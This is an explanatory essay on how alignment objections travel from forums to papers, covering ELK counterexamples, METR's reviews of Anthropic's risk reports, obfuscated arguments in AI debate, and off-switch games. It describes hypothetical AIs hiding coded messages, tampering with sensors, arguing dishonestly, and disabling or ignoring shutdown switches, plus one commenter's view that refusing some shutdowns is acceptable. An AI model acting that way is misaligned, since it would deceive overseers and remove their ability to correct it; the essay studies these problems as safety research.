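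Christiano answers that an AI could make its tampering slow to expose. In his example, it has to spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. A simple attack of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so the test detects it. He writes that undoing an attack of 1,100 steps, which takes 100 steps, would take longer than tampering from scratch. His formula contradicts this, because every attack takes at least 100 steps. But the argument works with larger numbers. An attack of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, while someone could tamper with an honest room in 200 steps, so the room with the most tampering looks the safest.

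### ARC's contest

In January 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ELK proposals, which entrants submitted by sharing a completed Google Docs template. Entrants agreed that ARC could publish their ideas with credit, and they could post their own entries after the contest or once ARC had published a counterexample. One person asked whether publishing a blog post straight away would disqualify them from the prize, arguing that immediate publication would be better for science. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire, at a time when ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. That helps explain the private format, because a hiring test works better when candidates can't read each other's answers.

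A proposal won a prize only if ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. If ARC added a counterexample in the comments during the contest, later entries had to deal with that one too.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for the first round, which covered 30 proposals from 25 people. In a comment under the forum version, David Dalrymple, who had already received $5,000 for a proposal made before the contest, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He had suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

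Viteri's quarter of the $5,000 comes from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. The rule averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. The finished idea counts as 1. If Viteri's comment comes first, it adds 0, because it isn't enough to produce the idea. If Dalrymple comes first, he has a 50% chance of producing the idea alone, so the comment adds the other 0.5. The average is 0.25, or $1,250. Dalrymple believed ARC had made the change. He could work out this share because the comment was public and he remembered reading it.

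The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the final results of its ELK prize in March 2022. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. The post lists 16 individuals or teams beside the most common prizewinning idea.

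That idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. An honest reporter should help more than a human simulator, which passes on only what a person would have believed anyway. The first counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its wording. If it can phrase each of ten answers in two equally natural ways, it can send the second AI any of 1,024 messages without changing what the answers mean to a person. It can therefore simulate the human and still help the second AI.

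Entrants responded by allowing only short answers and requiring all the answers to be consistent. ARC found a harder counterexample, in which the reporter encodes its message in answers about facts that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Developers could refuse to ask about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts uncertain. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about what a reporter can do, so it gave prizes to proposals that only the harder counterexample could defeat and honorable mentions to those that the simple code defeated.

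Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalizing sudden jumps in answers during training, based on a different weakness of the human simulator. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster in each of a series of robberies, the screen eventually goes up between two frames, and a person watching can no longer see it happen. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has barely changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but describes a very different world, so the honest reporter's answers jump as well.

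### What stayed in ARC's inbox

ARC said it would not post all the submissions and encouraged entrants to post their own. In May 2025, LessWrong's index of posts about ELK had three whose titles called them contest submissions and two more labeled "ELK Proposal", one of which was posted months after the deadline. Three other entrants linked to their entries in the comments under the results, and others published under less obvious titles. But the index had fewer than 40 posts of any kind from the first half of 2022, including ARC's own. Even if all of them were entries, about four-fifths of the 197 proposals never appeared there as separate posts.

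The objections are much better documented. ARC sorted the proposals into 16 families and published a counterexample or a main concern for each. The families cover about 90% of the entries, which leaves around 20 with no public description. ARC also wrote that several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but did not identify which counterexamples came from entrants. Readers can therefore learn from the public record why a type of proposal fails, but they usually can't check whether a particular entry belongs to that type.

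The comments under the results show why this matters. An entrant known only as P argued that ARC had no counterexample to the fifth of P's proposals. It trains a model to generate the predictor's internal state, z, from a question Q and an answer A, with a penalty for computation. To answer a new question, it tries every possible answer and picks the one that maximizes

P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A)

By Bayes' rule, that is the most probable answer given the predictor's state. P expected the penalty to favor honesty because going from "there is a diamond" to a representation of a diamond is simple. Working out every world in which a person would give that answer, including those with a screen in front of the camera, takes extra computation.

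ARC had grouped the proposal with those that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. P replied that hidden codes were not a problem, because the model is scored in training on how accurately it predicts z, and a code would only make that score worse. Christiano said he might have misunderstood and asked for more detail. Several long comments later, he realized he had been looking at P's second submission while P was defending the fifth. He then agreed that the fifth looked more promising than proposals a hidden code could defeat.

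He also sketched a new counterexample. The model trains only on cases where people answered correctly, so it learns to assume that no hidden tampering happened. It may fill in the camera footage first, and if the footage shows signs of tampering, it may stop assuming that the person was right. The answer "yes" then no longer implies that the diamond is there. Christiano said this was not yet a formal description and that the proposal was somewhat harder to defeat than a similar one in ARC's report. Without P's comments, outsiders could not have learned that ARC's published objection didn't fit the proposal.

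### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than private drafts. In November 2018 it announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which results stay inside the institute unless somebody decides to release them. MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) explains why. Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked the announcement on LessWrong, where it drew 12 comments. Readers could argue about the policy but couldn't look for counterexamples to research they hadn't seen.

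At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, but outsiders did not learn in detail what had gone wrong. Someone who has a similar idea today may have to rediscover the same problems.

MIRI was much more open about its arguments with other researchers. In late 2021 it published long chat logs in which Yudkowsky debated Christiano, Richard Ngo and others about how difficult alignment would be and how quickly AI would advance. The logs include false starts and misunderstandings that a finished essay would leave out. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, after failing several times to write a better-organized one. He wasn't happy with the list but published it because the alternative was to publish nothing.

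### When the evidence is private

Readers can usually check a counterexample, such as the one about imaginary sensors, by thinking it through, no matter who proposed it or where it was first written down. But when an objection is based on private observations, publishing the conclusion doesn't let outsiders check it.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

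The reviewers based part of their judgment on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has an appendix on monitoring, with sections on how Anthropic evaluated the monitoring and on its limitations. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's account with the reviewers' conclusion, but they can't see the examples that would help decide between them. Someone who reads only the public report is likely to trust the monitoring too much.

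Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. This is some reassurance that Anthropic did not soften the verdict, but the withheld examples are no easier to check.

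METR had more access for its next review, in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

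## How does an informal objection reach the published literature?

Most of the objections described so far stayed in threads, inboxes and chats. One exception is the obfuscated arguments problem, an objection to a proposal called AI safety via debate. It went from a private Google document to a forum post, and about four and a half years later to a paper with a theorem that partly answers it. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the proposal, took part at nearly every stage.

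### How debate is supposed to expose a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a person. Two systems receive a question and take turns making short statements. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the training rewards the winner. The purpose is to help people supervise answers they couldn't judge unaided.

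The hope is that a false conclusion always depends on a false premise or a bad inference, and that an honest debater can point to it. The liar then has to defend that part with smaller claims, at least one of which must again be wrong. This repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives an example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. To support the count of nine, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then that two primes lie between 5 and 10. The judge now only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where the only prime is 7, instead of counting all the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater might try to defend the claim by counting 5 in both halves of the range, so the honest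 debater asks whether "between" includes 5 and holds the opponent to the answer.

Irving and his coauthors supported this hope with a proof. If the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The objection starts from the fact that real debaters have limited computing power.

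### A thousand steps and one error

Suppose a debate halves the disputed argument in each round, so that ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. The dishonest debater defends a false answer with 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the answer is false, perhaps from a different line of reasoning, but has to guess which half to challenge in each round. The chance of guessing correctly all ten times is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the judge ends up checking a correct step, and the dishonest debater wins.

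The judge can't simply refuse to trust long arguments, because true conclusions often need them. A dishonest critic can insist that a sound argument of 1,024 steps has a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater did about the flawed one. Checking a step hardly helps, because a sound argument always passes and the flawed one passes 1,023 times in 1,024. A judge who starts at even odds and sees a correct step should be 50.02% confident that the argument is sound. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 512 steps.

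A robust argument is much easier to check. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the steps were wrong, 30 random checks would find an error about 95% of the time.

Fragile arguments are easy to build, at least in formal logic. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give a recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. The debater then splits each claim again with another uncertain statement. To defend A, for example, the debater picks B and makes two claims:

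- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A is true.

When A is true, both of these claims are true. When A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. If A is false, two rounds of splitting produce four claims, each equally likely to be the single false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. The debater who wrote the argument doesn't know where the error is either.

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is hard. They didn't think this example would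 defeat debate, since the honest debater might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a short proof. They were more worried about arguments that gave the judge no such clue.

### The experiments at OpenAI

They had found such arguments by watching people debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article in the online journal Distill, had recommended experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems. Safety research at the time often used simple games, but the weaknesses of human judges might appear only in realistic discussion.

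A team at OpenAI ran debates of this kind in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, well above chance, because a method for supervising very capable systems should give honesty a clear and systematic advantage.

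The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that depend more on understanding than on calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed the right answer but none of the debaters or experimenters could explain it.

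In the first version, the debaters wrote free text, 350 characters at a time, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably. The team then divided debates into rounds, in which each debater made two to four short claims, objected to the other's claims and continued with one disputed objection.

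This exposed a new trick: a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one round and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't yet know which point will decide the dispute. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team suggested questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier part, or going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

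One problem remained, which Barnes and colleagues called the long computation problem. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirted farther. As the honest debater, she couldn't find the flaw in that argument. The writeup was online by 12 February 2020, so the objection was public at least ten months before the post that gave it its present name.

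That post, *Debate update*, appeared on 23 December 2020. It reported that a dishonest debater could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every physics question the team had been studying, with examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For comparison, it showed parts of two honest arguments, which already had around 30 statements with less than half of each expanded. The largest disagreement at any endpoint was between about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a narrow physical claim to side with the honest debater.

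Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and linked to a Google document. They added the observation that people arguing in ordinary language could often create the problem, in a way that was hard to distinguish from honest play. The post gives examples but no success rates, so it shows that the problem can arise in practice but not how often.

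The objection is decisive against the original guarantee because the guarantee relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a conclusion only if the debaters could write out and check a whole argument for it.

### What the commenters added

One commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments. An author replied "Not systematically" but hoped somebody would. The same commenter suggested a second debate, about whether the first argument looked obfuscated. The author agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to fail in many cases. An expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have turned out messy in other physics problems, and that kind of experience is hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

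Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that the honest one could quote an unsupported sentence and demand support for it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only when the full argument is short enough to write down. Irving and two coauthors later proved a result about a very similar arrangement, though nothing in the public record suggests they took the idea from this comment.

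Someone else asked how the problem affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a model answers a hard question by combining its answers to easier ones. The brief reply was that a bad decomposition can include questions the model can't answer, and that nobody can tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking all of it. An author promised a post on this, but a later commenter looked for it and couldn't find it.

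The thread also records two readers who could not open the Google document with the earlier version of the objection.

### The first formal versions

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras released a paper on "doubly-efficient debate" in 2023 and presented it at a machine learning conference in 2024. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of an argument, the other challenges a step, and the judge checks it. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly. But the first debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, and for many questions that argument could be far too long.

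The natural way to shorten it is to let the debaters expand only the disputed parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 forum post about the same work, explains formally why this fails. The debaters share an oracle, a source of knowledge that answers some questions immediately and replies "I don't know" to others. A dishonest debater can build an argument entirely out of questions the oracle can't answer and make up the answers, with exactly one wrong. The opponent then has to check every step, so expanding only the disputed parts saves no work.

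The post also suggests a remedy. To test whether problems of that kind are solvable at all, the second debater could challenge the first to solve similar problems with planted solutions. This works in some cases and fails in others.

### Prover-estimator debate

A year later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do. The first debater, Alice, is the prover, and the second, Bob, is the estimator. A debate goes like this:

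1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the steps repeat.
5. In the last round a person judges the claim that is left. Alice gains if Bob's figure was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other.

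Alice also earns or loses smaller amounts along the way, depending on whether Bob's figures for the subclaims fit the figure he gave for the claim above them. Bob now only has to give sensible odds on where the error might be, rather than find it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct for the conclusion to hold. Alice splits it into ten parts, splits each part into ten, and splits each of those into ten again. Bob thinks the conclusion is false but has no idea where the error is, so he reports that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives the final step a 0.999 probability of being true. Alice says this is too low. If the step is correct, she gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, and if it is the wrong one, she loses 0.999.

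If Alice's argument contains one hidden error, her average gain from obfuscation is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. If the argument is sound, she gains 0.001 every time, so honesty is better for her, but only by 0.001. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to detect the difference, about as many checks as going through every step would take.

This is why the theorem needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better. If ten subclaims all have to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false.

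Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to give each favorable study about a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can then pick one she knows is sound, and his error is 0.25 instead of a tiny fraction.

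The theorem has two parts, in which d is the number of times that Alice splits a claim.

- *Completeness.* Suppose that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument. Then her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness.* For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob of comparable ability who keeps her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin of error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

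With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035 plus η. To guarantee that the honest Alice earns more, Bob has to get η below 0.0004, and the work he has to do grows with 1/η². It also grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

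Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice uses a fragile argument, she loses on average whether or not the argument is correct, so the protocol rejects some true claims instead of accepting false ones.

The June 2025 version contained a mistake in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became coauthors. A footnote in the version of 23 July 2026 explains the change.

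### What the theorem leaves open

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) posted a summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on the Alignment Forum the day after the paper came out, and Barnes responded in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. In her view, the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Those examples were about how to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the protocol rejects such arguments.

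She seems to be right. The post had already said that a judge could trust arguments that were small, or robust enough to be correct unless they contained many flaws. Stability is a precise version of the second condition, and Brown-Cohen and Irving credit the post with discussing the need for it. The theorem shows how to use robust arguments when nobody can find the individual errors. It doesn't show that most important questions have such arguments, and its authors say so.

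Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it in the second version. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment. The title had not changed by July 2026, though the abstract says only that the protocol "mitigates" the problem under certain assumptions. When another researcher asked her to elaborate, Barnes linked to a document she had written during discussions with Irving and others, so part of the criticism of the paper was again in a shared document.

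She described two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater can usually find a compact and stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and relied too little on independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can recognize when the debaters would know where the error in an argument was if it had one. For example, a mathematician can often judge a proposed lemma quickly even when the full proof is very long.

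Other commenters pointed out further assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar abilities, and that the result would not hold if Alice were stronger or very different. Another asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as always finding gloomy claims improbable. Irving accepted that such a bias could defeat the method regardless of the debate's rules.

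The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find him. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody can carry out, because it needs access to the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to dispute.

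Their example is again whether a majority of the papers in a field support a claim. If Alice says that two-thirds do when at most half actually do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie by picking one of her supporting papers at random. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper would reverse the result, so Bob can win by pointing that out.

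Over three rounds with ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. If every claim split into 99 papers or subclaims, there would be about 970,000 endpoints to search. The guarantee holds for each question, and honest play is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. The 2025 theorem guaranteed correct answers only on average and required a Bob adapted to a particular Alice. As recently as July 2026, a group that included the new paper's four authors wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary.

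Li and colleagues also proved a limit on protocols that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, as in all the earlier theory. If even the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, such a protocol needs a number of questions at least proportional to ρ^d to find a flaw. For 1,000 steps that all have to be correct, that is roughly 1,000 questions.

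In 2020 Barnes and Christiano said only that they saw no way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The new result proves that, within this model, no efficient method exists for fragile arguments. A better protocol would have to use some further fact about how people judge or how the debaters know what they know, which is close to Barnes's second hope.

### Four and a half years

Brown-Cohen submitted the first version of the prover-estimator paper on 16 June 2025, four years and almost six months after the December 2020 post.

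| Date | What appeared | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Several years before December 2020 | The general problem, from Irving and others | Private document |
| By 12 February 2020 | The long computation problem | Forum post |
| 23 December 2020 | The obfuscated arguments problem | Forum post |
| 20 June 2024 | A formal model of the problem | Forum post |
| 16 June 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | Paper |
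| 23 July 2026 | Version with the corrected theorem | Revised paper |
| October 2026 | A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits | Paper |

The 2025 paper contains a new protocol and a new proof, so most of the delay before it was not spent turning a post into a paper. Stating the objection formally took three and a half years, and even that version came out as a forum post.

People on the forums kept referring to the objection. Shah made it the top item in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* two weeks after the post appeared, and Barnes discussed debate on AXRP in April 2021. LessWrong lists about 60 posts and comments from January 2021 to July 2026 that link to the 2020 post, counting duplicates on a sister site. Five of them are descriptions of research areas that the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2025 to attract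 new researchers. By contrast, almost all of the links to Turner's impact measure post date from its first two years.

Still, the objection reached papers through a few people. Irving coauthored the original proposal, raised the problem in a private document, worked on the 2019 experiments and gave feedback on a draft of the December 2020 post. He then coauthored the 2023 paper and, while at the UK AI Security Institute, the 2025 one. The 2025 paper thanks Barnes for "good probing on the stability requirement". Irving and Brown-Cohen also coauthored, with four others, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which cites the early 2020 writeup.

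A wider group of researchers has begun to work on the problem. Chen, Li and Xun apparently learned of it from the 2025 preprint, and their October paper cites the 2020 post, though Brown-Cohen is a coauthor. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites the prover-estimator paper and a 2025 forum post on the theory of debate.

Somebody would probably have found the theoretical half of the objection without the post. The original proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a complexity theorist who dropped that assumption would soon run into difficulty, as Irving had before the experiments began. It is more doubtful that anyone would have found the experimental half. The 2025 paper still relies on the forum post for evidence that obfuscation arises in real debates. Irving wrote in June 2025 that later experiments had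 been too underpowered to detect the problem. If he is right, researchers who read only those experiments would have had little reason to look for it.

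## What is lost when an objection and its replies are kept in different places?

A few people carried the objection to debate from one document to the next, so someone who finds a later paper can trace it back. The dispute over assistance games is harder to trace. In an assistance game, a person and a robot both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, hopes such a robot will accept correction because people know something it doesn't. The best-known objection is on a wiki, a related one is in a short paper, and Russell's replies are in a blog post.

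### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off-switch alone

Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which derives the basic result from a game with one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once and prevent anyone from stopping it, announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

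Suppose the action is building a dam. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that people want the electricity, in which case the dam is worth 10, and a 30% chance that they would rather keep the valley, in which case it is worth −10. Building at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who decides rationally will allow a good dam and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone.

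Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

For the dam, that is the smaller of 7 and 3.

The paper also says the result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. If the person in the dam example gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 6, which is still more than 4, but by a smaller margin. The result is also weaker if the robot can learn about U from sources other than the switch. According to the paper's conclusion, the robot might then disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide.

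### What happens when the robot has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky based an objection on the same possibility in *Problem of fully updated deference*, which he wrote around 2017 for a wiki called Arbital and which is now on LessWrong. The dam robot has a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, study people and decide for itself. If the study gives the right answer 99 times in 100, this option is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.01 × 10 = 6.9, minus any value lost by doing the study. Asking a person who is wrong one time in ten is worth only 6.

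If the study favors the dam, the robot becomes 99.6% sure that the dam is good, and its estimates change:

| | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Value of building at once | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Value of asking and obeying the answer | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Chance that the dam is good, if the person presses the switch | 21% | 96% |

Before the study, a press of the switch convinces the robot that the dam is a mistake, but afterwards the robot attributes the press to human error.

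This does no harm if the robot has learned the right thing, but people want an off-switch in case it hasn't. Suppose the valley contains a burial ground, and flooding it would make the dam worth −50. The designers didn't think of burial grounds, so the robot's only two hypotheses are still 10 and −10. It correctly learns that people want electricity and becomes 99.6% sure that the dam is worth 10. When people rush to the switch, neither hypothesis explains why. The robot has already disabled the switch, so it builds the dam, leaving people 50 worse off than if it had shut down.

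Yudkowsky also argues that the robot has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it finishes learning, if it can predict that it will eventually know enough to act alone.

Yudkowsky considers several ways to keep the robot uncertain about its goal, and finds a problem with each. If the robot believes that watching people can't reveal the right goal, it has no reason to expect people to pursue that goal once it is off. If people's behavior is fairly good under every remaining candidate goal, and so doesn't reveal which is right, a capable robot can probably find something better under all of them. If no evidence could settle the question, the robot will maximize the average of the candidates, which is a fixed goal like any other. Yudkowsky wanted a robot that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after taking that expectation into account, but he had no formal way to build one.

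The off-switch theorem still holds, because it doesn't cover a robot with the wrong hypotheses. But the objection refutes the broader claim that uncertainty about human preferences is enough to make an AI correctable. The robot's starting hypotheses must also include something close to what people want, and the robot must interpret their behavior correctly.

### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, reached a similar conclusion by considering programming mistakes. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In his example, one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. That robot prefers the second action regardless of what it learns about θ or what people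 tell it.

The faulty robot's choice loses 50 when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, and nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, so people lose on average whatever they do. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If programmers force the robot to obey the button, people can score 0.9 on average, but only until the robot finds a route that avoids the place where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down.

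Carey explained that the earlier theorems assume the robot draws correct conclusions about θ, which a robot with a sign error doesn't do. He recommended a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, so that shutdown wouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. He thought such a system could probably still be described as an assistance game.

### Russell's replies

Scott Alexander tried for a long time to understand Yudkowsky's page, then explained it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his example, an AI's goal is to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It asks what the color is, learns that it is red, and then has no further use for humans. Alexander published Russell's comments on the essay together with Yudkowsky's answers.

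Russell's main reply was that the AI in this story starts by giving zero probability to every goal people actually have. A sensible designer would begin with a broad range of hypotheses, and the AI would ask permission and act cautiously while it narrowed them down. Even if it settled on a goal that was 0.1% off, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably much more than they could achieve alone. He also questioned whether "keep observing" was a way around the switch. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it, and if it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask first.

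Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and he expected that by then any learning rule people can currently write down would have settled on something disastrous. Alexander thought the main question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct, and he declined to take a side.

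Part of the disagreement is about what "0.1% different" means. Alexander had used the phrase for a small difference between the AI's goal and the human one, while Russell defined it as a small loss in the final result. A small difference in goals can cause a large loss. The robot in the dam example has left out only one of the many things people care about, but the loss is 50.

Another researcher replied on LessWrong that such an assistant would refuse some shutdowns, and that this was fine, just as parents don't kill themselves because an angry toddler wishes them dead. An AI with billions of years ahead of it would also have good reason to be patient, since spending a thousand years on one question would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. But the researcher agreed that a small error in how the AI interprets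 people might be fatal. The approach also seemed a poor fit for deep learning, where developers can train a system's behavior but can't choose how it reasons.

### Work since the exchange

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files that suits either an old or a new operating system. The AI knows which system its code suits, the person knows which system is running, and all four combinations are equally likely.

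| Value of running the code | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

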